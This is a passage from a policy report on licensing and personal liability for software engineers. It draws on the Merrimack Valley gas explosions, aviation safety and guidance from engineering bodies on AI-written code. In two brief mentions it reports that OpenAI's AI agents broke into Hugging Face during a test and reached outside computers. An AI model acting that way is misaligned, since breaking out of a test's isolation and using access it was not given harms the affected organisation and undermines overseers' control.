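These results conflict less than they seem to. The midwife study measured what happened when licensing was introduced in an occupation where many people lacked basic training, while the studies of dentists and home services mostly compared stricter rules with looser ones. A software licence would also be new, so the midwife study is the better comparison in that respect. But many programmers have degrees, and employers test them before hiring them, so they would probably learn less from a basic exam than midwives learned from licensing in 1910.

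### What lawsuits do to doctors

Most research on liability is about medicine. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over careless treatment but their families could. Both groups could sue civilian hospitals, so active-duty patients gained the right to sue when their base hospital closed and they moved to civilian care. By comparing these patients with the families, Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

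That suggests that the threat of a lawsuit made doctors order more treatment without making patients safer. It is weaker evidence about personal liability, because a family member who sued over treatment in a military hospital sued the federal government, not the doctor. The doctors also had licences, training and hospital supervision whether or not a patient could sue. Most programmers have no licence to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit might make them more careful than it makes doctors.

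Other studies found that liability does improve care. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable hospital injuries rose in five states that capped malpractice damages in the mid-2000s, compared with other states. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), a study of American births, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod also found more complications where states capped damages for pain and suffering. But complications fell where states stopped making one defendant pay another's share of the damages, a change that ties what doctors owe more closely to their own mistakes.

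The Currie and MacLeod result is the most useful to supporters of personal liability because it suggests that who pays matters, as well as how much. But a doctor treats one patient at a time and usually knows whose decision caused the harm. A fault in a large program may come from dozens of people's work, so a court would find it much harder to determine each person's share of the responsibility. And if the employer's insurance pays for everything, the engineer has less reason to respond to liability than these studies imply.

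### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On September 13, 2018, natural gas caused fires and explosions in three Massachusetts communities. The unlicensed engineer who wrote the work plan left out a vital step. NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) gives the fullest account.

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource, was replacing old cast-iron gas mains in Lawrence with plastic ones. Gas arrived at about 75 pounds per square inch, and 14 regulator stations cut the pressure to about half a pound before the gas went to homes. Each station had two regulators, one of them a backup. Each regulator sensed the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a sensing line and opened to let in more gas when the pressure fell.

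At the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines for both the regulator and its backup ran to the old cast-iron main. Columbia Gas installed the new plastic main in 2016 and connected it to the same system, which caused no trouble while the old main was still in use. Shortly before 4 p.m. on September 13, a crew about half a mile away shut off the old main, as the plan instructed. Pressure in the old main dropped, so both regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into the low-pressure system.

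Staff in the company's Ohio control room received an alarm at 4:04 p.m. but could not close any valves remotely. A technician reached the station and cut the flow at about 4:30. At 5:19, employees still measured 2.5 pounds per square inch at a nearby home, about five times the normal pressure.

One house exploded and its chimney fell onto a car, killing 18-year-old Leonel Rondon. Another 22 people went to the hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, and officials asked more than 50,000 people to evacuate. Many customers had no gas for heating or hot water for up to three months. The accident cost about $1.7 billion, according to *Pipeline Safety* (2023), a set of rules that the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, proposed in response.

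### How the sensing lines disappeared from the plan

The engineer who wrote the plan had a degree in mechanical engineering and about a year's experience when he took on the project in 2015. He had an engineer-in-training certificate but, according to the NTSB, had not met the experience requirement for the PE exam. His training had included a 2015 company notice about this danger, which warned that a regulator would open if it lost contact with the pressure in the main, and that this could cause a catastrophe. But the notice required precautions only for digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, and this crew was more than 2,000 feet away.

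He relied mainly on the company's digital maps, which did not show sensing lines. Paper records did show them, but employees kept these in several places, including technicians' vans. He later said he had talked to the department that maintained the regulators and had come away thinking he did not need to do anything more.

Other people knew about the lines. In October 2016 the construction leader sent an email saying that the crew would eventually move them. He had already signed one review of a plan that did not mention them, and he signed two more after the email. The regulator department did not sign any of the reviews, because company procedure made its signature optional. The project then stopped for more than a year, and almost all the staff changed.

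Two licensed Professional Engineers also approved the project. One supervised the plan's author and the other was the company's director of field engineering. Both told investigators that they had not checked every step. Massachusetts exempted utilities from its licensing law at the time, so neither had to take responsible charge of the work or seal the plan.

### Would a seal have caught the mistake?

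Two months after the explosions, NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) concluded that review by every department, together with a PE's seal, would probably have caught the omission. That may well be right, but the departmental review might have been enough without the seal.

The NTSB was more guarded about the seal in its final report. It found that a seal would show that a qualified professional had approved the plans. This does not establish that the professional would have noticed the missing step. The NTSB named "weak engineering management" as the probable cause and the system's inadequate protection against high pressure as a contributing factor. It recommended that other states require a seal, but it did not compare accident rates between states that already required one and states that did not.

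Investigators identified several other precautions that could have prevented the accident or limited the damage:

| Precaution | What went wrong in 2018 | Does it require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | The digital maps omitted the sensing lines | No |
| Review by the regulator department | Its signature was optional | No |
| A formal study of how the system could fail | The company did not do one for this project | No |
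| A technician at the regulator station | Nobody was there to close the valves | No |
| Pressure protection that a single mistake cannot disable | Both regulators depended on the old main | No |
| A PE's seal | No PE was in responsible charge | Yes |

The best argument for requiring the seal is that it would have changed the supervisor's job. He had a Massachusetts licence and had first worked for the company as a student in 1984. If the law had required him to seal the plan, he would have had to direct the work, and the board could have disciplined him for approving a plan he had not checked. He might then have asked what else was connected to the old main.

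But he would have had the same incomplete maps. Licensed engineers can also seal work without checking it properly, as Gillum did with the Hyatt Regency drawings. A seal would probably have made the mistake more likely to be caught, but a compulsory review by the regulator department would probably have helped more, because its technicians worked with the sensing lines. Even that review might have failed, because the construction leader knew about the lines and signed anyway.

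A gas company in El Paso had made the same mistake in 1977. It shut off a cast-iron main that had sensing lines attached, and the high pressure that followed caused fires across seven blocks. The NTSB investigated and called that accident nearly identical to the one in Massachusetts. A good exam for gas engineers could include such a case and so spread knowledge of the danger, much as licensing spread basic medical knowledge among midwives. The general PE exams would be less likely to cover it.

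Software can fail in a similar way when a programmer removes an old component that seems unused but that another part of the system depends on. An engineer who sealed the change would be more likely to look for such dependencies, but would still need accurate records to find them.

### What Massachusetts and the other states did

On December 31, 2018, less than four months after the explosions, the governor of Massachusetts signed a law requiring a PE's stamp on plans for gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. The law took effect immediately.

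The state took until September 2021 to settle the details. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Order Adopting Final Regulations* (2021) defined which documents need a stamp and rejected the gas companies' request to seek exceptions for whole types of work. The department's draft guidelines had barred engineers from stamping generic plans and required the engineer and the company to make sure the steps were in the right order, a requirement that directly addresses what went wrong in Lawrence.

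The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities also requires the engineer to have, in addition to a PE licence, "Sufficient Knowledge" of gas systems, including the particular company's design and procedures. A software law could copy this rule, so that an engineer who knew only banking software could not approve a pacemaker's software.

In September 2019 the NTSB urged the other states that exempted gas projects to end their exemptions. It counted 31 such states and asked their governors to reply within 90 days, according to NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020). In 2021 it corrected the count to 34. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, complained that every state requires a licence to cut hair but most let people design gas systems without one, according to ENR's *Mass. Gas Leak Follows NTSB Final Report, Call for Reforms*. The comparison is awkward for supporters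 of licensing because critics often cite barbers as a job that should not need a licence.

At least two of the 34 have since moved towards requiring a licence. Maryland's *Md. Code Regs. 20.55.10.04* requires a licensed engineer to approve certain kinds of gas project. Nevada's *AB173* (2021) required the state's utilities commission to decide which work by gas company employees needs a PE licence. By early 2020, officials or engineering societies in Virginia, Illinois and Maine had begun to consider changes, and New York's legislature had a bill to end the state's exemption. These early steps do not show how many states eventually changed their rules.

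Gas companies objected to making the licence the only acceptable qualification. The American Gas Association (2019) warned Massachusetts that relying on PEs alone could create a backlog of projects and exclude people who knew a particular company's pipes. The APGA (2019), which represents publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that reviewers need the right knowledge but denied that a PE licence is the only way to verify it. The American Gas Association's *Skills and Experience for Effectively Designing Natural Gas Systems* argues that a licence cannot replace first-hand experience of gas systems. These companies have a financial interest in the question because they would have to pay for the extra reviews. But two licensed engineers had approved the Lawrence project, which gives some support to the point about experience and local knowledge.

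An amendment in the House (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019) would have required a PE licensed in the relevant state to approve every gas distribution project before construction. The law that Congress passed in December 2020, part of which is named after Leonel Rondon, instead accepts a PE, a subject matter expert or another employee with the necessary skills.

The rules PHMSA proposed in 2023 rely heavily on other precautions. Companies would have to keep records of their pressure controls for the life of the pipeline, and put a qualified person on site during risky work if they could not monitor and shut off the gas remotely. New low-pressure stations would need at least two forms of protection, designed so that a single event would be less likely to disable both. PHMSA estimated that all its proposals together would cost about $110 million a year. At that price, they would pay for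 themselves if they prevented one accident as costly as Merrimack Valley every 15 years.

If NiSource's accident rate falls, it will be hard to tell how much the PE's seal contributed, because the company made other safety changes too. Since January 2019 it has required a PE's seal on complex projects, including any that need a temporary bypass pipe, as the Lawrence work did. It also mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs, made reviews stricter and began installing automatic pressure controls.

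### Why failed designs do not settle the question

Individual disasters are weak evidence of how well seals work. Critics can cite sealed designs that killed people, such as the Hyatt Regency walkways and the Florida bridge, and supporters can cite the unsealed plan in Lawrence. But the law requires a seal on the design of nearly every large bridge, so nearly every large bridge that falls will have a sealed design, even if seals prevent most collapses. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to know how many similar bridges stayed up with a seal and how many would have stayed up without one.

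These cases do show that a seal does not guarantee safety, though few supporters claim it does. NSPE acknowledged in *After Tragedy Calls End License Exemption* that licensing every engineer would not prevent every accident, and that engineers without licences are not necessarily incompetent.

### How aviation became safer

Aviation has an excellent safety record, although aircraft designers do not need PE licences. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US airliner killed more than one person. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each aircraft design and the factory that builds it, and inspectors check how airlines maintain their planes. Pilots and mechanics need federal licences, and a mechanic who signs for a repair can lose that licence if the work is bad. Personal accountability in aviation therefore falls mostly on the people who fly and repair aircraft.

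The aviation industry also learns unusually well from mistakes. The NTSB investigates crashes to find out why they happened, not who should pay, and federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report errors confidentially to NASA. The FAA normally does not punish someone who promptly reports an accidental violation. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA began to study accident data together and agree on remedies. The FAA credits that work with helping to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

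Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so the effect of any one rule is hard to isolate. The system can also fail, as it did before the 737 MAX crashes, when the FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing's own employees. Still, aviation is good evidence that a dangerous industry can become very safe without licensing its designers as PEs, if someone outside the company checks the product and investigates accidents.

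Personal liability may make it harder to learn from accidents. An engineer who expects to lose a licence or face a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet about a mistake that injured nobody. A software board could reduce this problem by copying the FAA's lenient treatment of people who report their own honest errors, while still punishing those who falsify tests or ignore known dangers.

Most software has no equivalent of the NTSB. The federal government created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major hacks, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI brought it in. A licensing board could demand test records from an engineer who had sealed a release, whether or not the company agreed. But the board would be judging whether that engineer had been careless, and much of what went wrong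 in Lawrence involved people who would never have sealed the plan.

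## Whether one person can take charge of modern software

The two licensed engineers who approved the gas project in Lawrence had not checked every step of it, and a plan for one gas main is tiny compared with the software in a new car. That software is often estimated at around 100 million lines, which would take someone reading 1,000 lines a day about 400 working years. No engineer could read all of it before sealing it, but responsible charge has never meant doing all the work oneself, and a software lead could meet some of its requirements quite easily.

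### The requirements one by one

North Carolina's rules are a good test of whether one person can take charge of modern software because they divide responsible charge into parts. NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026) lists these parts for engineers in the state.

Authority is the easiest requirement to meet. The engineer must be able to change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and when finished. Software teams commonly use tools that can block any change until a named person approves it, and that record who changed each line and when. Few engineers on building sites have records that good. But the engineer must also use this authority, so a lead who approved 200 changes a day without reading them would not meet the requirement. The company would also have to stop managers from overruling the lead on release dates.

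The engineer must be personally aware of the scope of the work, its limits and special requirements. The lead engineer on an insulin pump's software can do this because the pump has one purpose, but the lead on a general chatbot can't list everything people will ask it to do.

A person can be more or less able to answer questions about engineering decisions. The pump's lead should know why the record of recent doses survives a battery change, but could reasonably ask a colleague how the history screen sorts its entries.

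The hardest requirement to meet is "full professional knowledge of and control over" the work, which rules out any large program if read literally. But the engineer responsible for a skyscraper doesn't personally size every bolt, and even NSPE accepts decisions others make under the engineer's direction. A sensible reading for software would require the lead to know how the program fits together, which parts could hurt someone, and what evidence shows those parts work. New Mexico's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, might be easier to satisfy, since it defines responsible charge as responsibility for the "direction, control and supervision" of the work.

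An engineer cannot take charge of software just by agreeing to be held responsible for it. Rule text published by the Wisconsin Legislature rules out "mere assumption" of responsibility without control of the work, as well as taking charge of work in which the engineer lacks technical proficiency.

### Large teams and borrowed code

The lead of a large team depends on other people to report problems. Suppose three layers of managers separate the programmers from the engineer who seals the program, and each layer passes on 90 percent of the serious problems it hears about. Then 73 percent of those problems (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the engineer. Large construction projects have the same difficulty. In Lawrence, the construction leader knew about the sensing lines, but the plan never included them.

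Several engineers can share the job. Under a Utah statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, an engineer who seals a plan partly prepared by other licensed professionals must identify the portion he or she is responsible for and review it thoroughly. A car's braking and steering programs could have separate signers in the same way. The danger would then be a mismatch between the programs. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thrust in imperial units and another team's software treated the figures as metric. Someone would therefore also have to seal how the parts work together.

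Code from outside the company is harder for one engineer to take charge of. North Carolina lets an engineer take responsible charge of subcontractors and other non-employees, according to NC Construction News' *Law*. The State of Nebraska's *Nebraska Administrative Code* lets an engineer seal a part of a project that licensed consultants prepared, if the engineer reviewed that part and coordinated its preparation. Open-source code usually fails both tests, because its volunteers don't take direction from the engineer, few of them are licensed, and they often finished the code years before the project began.

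Reading the code may not help much either. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust and had hidden part of the back door in files that looked like test data. Freund became suspicious because logins were taking half a second too long.

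Structural engineers specify a grade of steel and rely on the mill's certificate that it meets the standard, without supervising the mill. An engineer who signs for software has no such certificate for open-source code, which normally comes with a licence that disclaims any warranty. The signer can still take charge of choosing the component, testing it for the product and limiting the damage it could do. For example, an insulin pump could run open-source Bluetooth code on a separate chip that cannot trigger a dose.

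### Sealing a program that keeps changing

An engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge knows roughly what will be standing there in thirty years, while an online service may change several times in a morning. Engineers do revise sealed drawings, sometimes after the person who sealed them has left. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) reports that an NCEES committee decided in 2026 that the existing model rules on this were adequate. But software would go through far more revisions than any set of drawings.

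An engineer's seal could cover one exact version of a program, the process for changing it, or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| What the engineer seals | What an update needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One exact version | A new seal | Too slow for software that changes daily |
| The process for making changes | No new seal, if the team follows the process | A bad change can pass every check |
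| A safety case | A new seal only if the change affects the argument | The argument may be wrong |

Having an engineer seal each version of the software is practical for a pump that gets two updates a year. It is also consistent with the model rule that any change to a file voids its digital signature. But if a proper check takes one engineer three days and a company releases five updates a day, the company needs 15 engineers who do nothing but check updates.

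Under a sealed process, the engineer would decide which tests every change must pass, who must review it, and how to withdraw it if something goes wrong. This is far from direct control, because the engineer might never see the change that injures someone.

A safety case allows a compromise in which the engineer seals the software again only when an update undermines the evidence for its safety. For a drug pump, the main claim might be that it will not give a dangerous dose. One supporting claim is that the pump keeps a record of recent doses, and the evidence is a set of tests that includes changing the battery. An update that moves the record to a different kind of memory undermines that evidence, so the engineer would have to test and seal the software again. An update that changes the menu colours would not need a new seal.

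A safety case, the written argument that a system is safe, can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. An engineer's license might have made someone more careful about that assumption, but it wouldn't have supplied the missing analysis.

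For safety-critical software, the best choice is probably for the engineer to seal the safety case, the process for deciding when a change requires the safety case to be reviewed again, and exact versions of the most dangerous parts.

The safety case also has to state what the system is for, because people use software in ways its makers did not expect. The Patriot missile system counted time in tenths of a second and stored one-tenth slightly inaccurately, with an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per count. Its designers expected it to run for a few hours at a time. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours:

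*error = 0.000000095 × 10 counts a second × 3,600 seconds × 100 hours = 0.34 seconds*

An incoming Scud missile travels more than 500 metres in that time. The system looked for it in the wrong place, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had already warned users about "very long" run times but had not said how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

An engineer could reasonably have sealed that system for eight hours of continuous use, if the seal stated the limit and the operators knew it. A board could then hold the signer responsible for the stated uses and for any misuse a competent engineer would expect. Few products have a limit this easy to state.

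### How much AI-written code can one person read?

Anthropic disclosed that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's securities filing. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work there in August. Anthropic is not a typical software company, and more code does not mean proportionally more useful work. But a signer elsewhere might soon face AI-written code on a similar scale.

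Suppose a medical software company saw the same increase, on these assumptions:

- It has 20 engineers, who each used to add 50 lines a day.
- With AI, each adds 45 times as much, or 2,250 lines.
- The licensed engineer can read 200 lines an hour carefully, for five hours a day.

Before AI, the team added 1,000 lines a day, and the signer could just about read them all. Now it adds 45,000 a day, and the signer can read 2.2 percent of them. Reading everything would take 45 people, more than twice the size of the team. If AI wrote 90 percent of the lines, people would still write 4,500 a day, which is also too many for one person to read.

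Spot checks would not help much. If ten one-line faults were scattered through a day's code, a signer who read a random 2.2 percent of it would have about a 20 percent chance of coming across any of them.

The signer would do better to read only the code that could cause harm. If only 2 percent of the new lines could affect a dose, that is 900 lines, which one person can read in a day. This works only if the team has correctly identified the dangerous code and kept it separate. The pump update that erased the dose record was supposed to save battery power, so a team might well have classed it as harmless.

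Another AI model could review the other 98 percent. It would catch many mistakes, but if it was trained in much the same way as the model that wrote the code, it may miss what that model missed. The signer would also need evidence of how often the reviewer is wrong.

### What engineering bodies expect of the signer

Engineering bodies agree that using AI does not reduce the signer's responsibility. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) gives the simplest reason: "AI cannot be held accountable". The bodies differ more on how much checking the signer has to do.

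Delegates to the August 2025 annual meeting of NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in engineering and surveying. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the text to its licensees in January 2026 as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, engineers must not use AI to work outside their competence. They must validate "all critical processes", check AI output independently before using it, and document the methods, data sources and assumptions. The word "critical" would help an engineer signing off on software, who could concentrate on the dangerous parts. However, the statement is only guidance, and the board told engineers that it was not part of Idaho's law or rules.

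None of the motions listed for the 2026 NCEES meeting mentions AI in its title. The committees were more worried about forged seals. Lance Kinney, who chaired the licensure committee, presented on rethinking the purpose of a seal, which could mean replacing the image of a stamp with the kind of digital authentication banks use. Software companies already sign their releases with similar technology, so the change would make a software seal easier to introduce. In May 2026, a New Jersey legislative committee advanced a bill for a model policy on how licensed professionals use generative AI (Woolston, 2026, *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros*).

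The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved the strictest guidelines on AI in July 2025. They require the signer to oversee all the data that goes into the AI tool, fully understand its output, and be capable of reproducing that output without AI. At 50 lines a day, one programmer would need 900 working days to rewrite a single day's code from the example above. "Capable" may refer to skill and not to time, but reproducing the output is still an odd test for software, because two competent programmers will write different programs for the same job. A fairer test would require the signer to work out independently what the program should do and check that it does so. For example, an engineer can calculate by hand that the insulin pump should give 6 units and then check the dose it gives.

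NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the society's ethics code to an invented case. An environmental engineer uses AI to draft a groundwater report, then checks the facts against journal articles. The engineer also uses an unfamiliar AI tool to draft plans for changes to the site's infrastructure, but only skims them. The client finds that some dimensions don't line up and that the plans leave out safety features required by local rules.

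NSPE's ethics board found that the engineer kept control of the report by reviewing it thoroughly, but acted wrongly by uploading the client's data without permission and leaving out citations. It also found that sealing the plans was unethical because the engineer had not been in responsible charge of them. The board compared AI to an intern, whose supervisor should set the limits of the task, challenge the answer and understand it before accepting it. It encouraged engineers to consider telling clients when AI had done a large part of the work, but did not find a general duty to do so.

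The decision on the report is more lenient than NSPE's usual position that reviewing finished documents is not enough for responsible charge. The engineer had supplied the information and refined the prompts, but AI wrote the whole first draft. If that counts as control, a software lead who writes the specification, directs the AI and thoroughly checks the result could also be in responsible charge. However, thorough checking is harder than it would be with an intern's work, because AI can produce 45,000 lines a day.

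ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) looks at the same question from the perspective of engineering firms and their insurers. The institute, which is linked to a trade association for engineering companies, interviewed 21 people, including lawyers, insurers, public clients and licensing officials. The lawyers and insurers thought firms would be liable for relying on AI output without proper review, but not merely because the AI had made a mistake. Licensing officials wanted the signer involved throughout the work. Several interviewees advised firms to record how they reached decisions, including which of the AI's assumptions they accepted or rejected, but not every prompt.

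The institute also warns that as AI improves, engineers will have to look for subtler mistakes. It adds that firms may one day have to explain why they did not use AI to check their work. A software signer would then risk liability both for trusting an AI reviewer too much and for not using one. The institute chose the 21 people for their experience, so their agreement does not show what most engineers or courts think.

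### Signing for a trained model

This guidance is for engineers who use AI to design something else. Someone who signed for an AI model itself would have a harder job, because NCEES wants AI results to be verifiable and nobody can trace how a trained model reaches its answers.

In one respect a trained model is easier to seal than ordinary software. The numbers that make it up stay the same until somebody retrains it, so an engineer can seal one exact file. But the company can change how the model behaves by rewriting its instructions or giving it new tools, so the seal would have to cover those too. The engineer could then vouch for several things that people did:

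- where the training data came from and what the team removed
- which tests the team ran on that exact model, and the results
- which limits surround the model, such as a maximum insulin dose or a list of computers an agent may reach
- who can shut the model down, and how quickly

None of this tells the public how the model will respond to a request that nobody tested.

Some people think it is enough for one person to sign off on these decisions. In comments to NIST, NSPE (2021) asked for a licensed engineer, or someone else with suitable education, exams and experience, to be responsible for decisions about protecting the public from an AI application. That person would not need to have written the program. Sharma similarly proposes that one person approve the finished product.

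The best argument for this view is that engineers already sign for things they cannot fully inspect. Before designing foundations for a building that covers 2,000 square metres, an engineer may drill ten boreholes, each 10 centimetres wide, which sample about 0.004 percent of the ground. The engineer tests the soil, allows a margin for what the boreholes missed, and seals the design.

But engineers have long experience of how soil varies and how large the safety margin should be, and soil does not behave differently because someone is testing it. Developers of general AI models have no agreed safety margin. For a narrow model inside firm limits, such as one that suggests insulin doses below a fixed maximum, the comparison with soil is fairly good. For a general chatbot, the signature would show only that a qualified person had tested it carefully and thought the remaining risk acceptable.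 The signature would still be useful if that person had the power to refuse to sign and was not there just to take the blame.

The law would probably need to change first, since an engineer who only reviews a finished model is not in responsible charge under NSPE's definition. A statute could fix this by making testing and the release decision the work that the engineer seals. The engineer would be in charge from the first test plan to the release decision, and the seal would state that it covered nothing else. The statute would also have to define "release" broadly enough to cover tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule requiring a signature before an agent could reach outside computers might have led someone to check the test's isolation first.

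## What happened when software licences were offered in Texas, nationally and in Canada

A law that required licensed engineers to sign for software would need enough of them to do so. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and two Canadian provinces announced their own rules in 1999. American engineers could take a national software engineering exam from 2013 to 2019, but very few did. How much that matters for a compulsory licence depends on why so few took it. Better exams would help if the exams discouraged people, but not if people had no use for a licence.

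### The first software licences in Texas

The Texas legislature created the state's engineering board in 1937, after a gas explosion killed nearly 300 students and teachers at a school in New London. In 1965 the legislature exempted employees of private companies from licensing because industry thought the requirement too restrictive, according to a history by the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. Most programmers in Texas therefore did not need a licence when the board turned to software in the 1990s.

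The board had long licensed some people who wrote software, but as electrical, industrial or control-systems engineers. In June 1998 it made software engineering a field of its own. John Speed, who ran the board at the time, set out the terms in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999). There was no exam in the subject yet, so the board used a power it had gained in 1997 to waive exams for experienced people. An applicant needed:

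- a degree in engineering, computer science or another mathematical or scientific subject that the board accepted
- 16 years of engineering experience, or 12 with an accredited engineering degree
- references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers

People with doctorates could get an exam waiver after four or six years, according to the spring newsletter of the Texas Board of Professional Engineers (1998).

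These terms were hard for most programmers to meet. A computer science graduate who applied in 1998 had to have been doing engineering work since 1982, a year after the IBM PC came out. Applicants also needed five licensed engineers to vouch for them, which was difficult in a field where hardly anyone had a licence.

Speed wrote that the board's idea of software engineering covered software for machines, electrical devices, power systems and other engineered products, but not most financial or business software. The industrial exemption still covered a manufacturer's employees if they worked only on its products and never used the title "engineer" outside the company. Someone without a licence could write payroll software and call the work "code writing", but calling it software engineering was against the law.

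In May 1998 the computer scientist Donald Bagert predicted that other states would soon follow Texas, according to a summary in *CFCSEIC News Briefs Week Ending May 15, 1998*, a Defense Department newsletter, but they were slow to do so. Texas had reportedly issued 44 software engineering licences by May 2002. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers' *Agency Strategic Plan for Fiscal Years 2009-2013* (2008) listed 50,119 licensed engineers of all kinds, so software engineers were probably fewer than one in a thousand.

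In 2006 the board stopped granting licences on experience alone. From then until a software exam existed, a software engineer who wanted a Texas licence had to pass the PE exam in another field.

### Seven sittings of a national exam

Texas then looked for partners to create an exam. It joined NSPE, IEEE-USA and the IEEE Computer Society in a group that began working with NCEES in 2007, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES approved the plan in August 2009, after ten state boards sent letters of support. Their support did not oblige these boards to require anyone to take the exam.

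The sponsors had some reason for optimism, because two-thirds of the software engineers working in industry supported a licensing exam in a survey by the IEEE Computer Society. But supporting an exam in a survey takes far less effort than the months of study needed to take one.

NCEES planned to choose the exam's topics by asking software engineers which knowledge mattered most for protecting the public. The finished exam had 80 multiple-choice questions and lasted eight hours. It covered the stages of a software project, from requirements through design and testing to maintenance, and had a section on safety, security and privacy.

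Candidates first took the Professional Engineer exam in software engineering in April 2013. NCEES counted 81 candidates nationwide over the first five annual sittings, or about 16 a year. Another 19 registered for the April 2018 sitting.

Under NCEES policy, a committee must review any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and advise whether to keep it. The software exam had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017. In January 2018 the committee considered the number of candidates and the chances of attracting more, and recommended ending the exam. The NCEES board agreed the next month, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

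The rule requires only a review, and the nuclear engineering exam still exists even though it had 13 first-time candidates in 2024–25. The committee must therefore have some discretion, and its doubts about whether the software exam would ever attract more candidates may have mattered as much as the low numbers.

Even in Texas, which had done the most to create the exam, only eight people were scheduled to take it at the last sitting. Four passed, three failed and one did not turn up or got no grade, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas Principles and Practice of Engineering Examination by Discipline*. The state had 1,230 candidates scheduled for the civil engineering exam that month.

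### Why so few people wanted the licence

One common explanation is the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which candidates had to pass first. Aaron Collins, an engineering dean who sat on IEEE-USA's licensing committee, thought it kept out many competent software engineers because their studies had not prepared them for it. Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's exams, told NSPE that if people with software engineering degrees weren't taking the Fundamentals exam, they probably weren't going to take the PE exam either.

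The Fundamentals exam surely put some people off, but software engineers also showed little interest where they did not have to take it. The first Texas applicants skipped it, though they had to meet the long experience requirement. Britain offers a better comparison, because software engineers there could become Chartered Engineers without the American exam. The title, which restricts nobody else's work, required a degree, training, experience and an interview, though substantial experience could replace the training and sometimes even the degree. Yet Trevor Burridge, a freelance consultant in Britain, wrote in a note printed with Speed's article that after almost a decade only a small minority of software developers had bothered to apply, though that was one consultant's impression.

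The figures for three related PE exams also suggest that the Fundamentals exam was not the main problem. NCEES reported these results for first-time candidates in 2024–25:

| PE exam | First-time candidates | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | 2,632 | 58% |
| Electronics, controls and communications | 172 | 69% |
| Computer engineering | 21 | 67% |

Candidates for the power, electronics and computer exams normally take the same Fundamentals exam, in electrical and computer engineering. A programmer may find it harder than a power engineer does, but an electronics engineer should not. Even so, the power exam had 15 times as many first-time candidates as the electronics exam and 125 times as many as the computer exam.

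The most likely reason for the gap is a difference in legal requirements. Power engineers often design wiring for large buildings or equipment for public works, which needs a seal. Electronics engineers are usually covered by the industrial exemption, which varies by state. NCEES had earlier dropped its exams in aeronautical and manufacturing engineering, fields where most people work for manufacturers. Miller gave the same reason for software, saying it is hard to get people to take an exam if the boards do not regulate the work.

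Employers could have asked for the licence even though the law did not require it, but David Vickers, another member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, wrote in IEEE-USA InSight that they had little incentive to. Courts and customers did not expect a careful company to use licensed software engineers, and even small firms selling safety-related products to cities did not need them. Some public bodies wanted to require licensed engineers but could not find enough. Burridge described a similar problem in Britain, where employers did not ask for chartered engineers because there were so few, and developers did not apply for chartered status because employers did not ask for it.

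In 2008 Texas charged most engineers $235 a year to renew a licence, a fee the board said was the highest in the country. An exempt employee who kept a licence would have paid this even though the job did not require one.

The lack of any requirement, from the law or from employers, therefore explains the low number of candidates better than the Fundamentals exam does. Few people take a licensing exam they don't need, so the 81 candidates are poor evidence of what would happen if the licence were compulsory.

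### Who could sign today?

The low numbers would still be a practical problem for a state that passed a law requiring a seal on safety-critical software. The Texas Administrative Code still lists software among the branches of engineering, but NCEES has no exam for it.

Collins recommends that software engineers who can pass the Fundamentals exam take the computer engineering exam, which is mainly about embedded systems (computers built into other products). It covers software design, quality assurance, operating systems and security, as well as processors, other hardware and networks. This is reasonable for someone who programs an insulin pump, but much of the exam would be irrelevant to someone who trains AI models or runs an online service.

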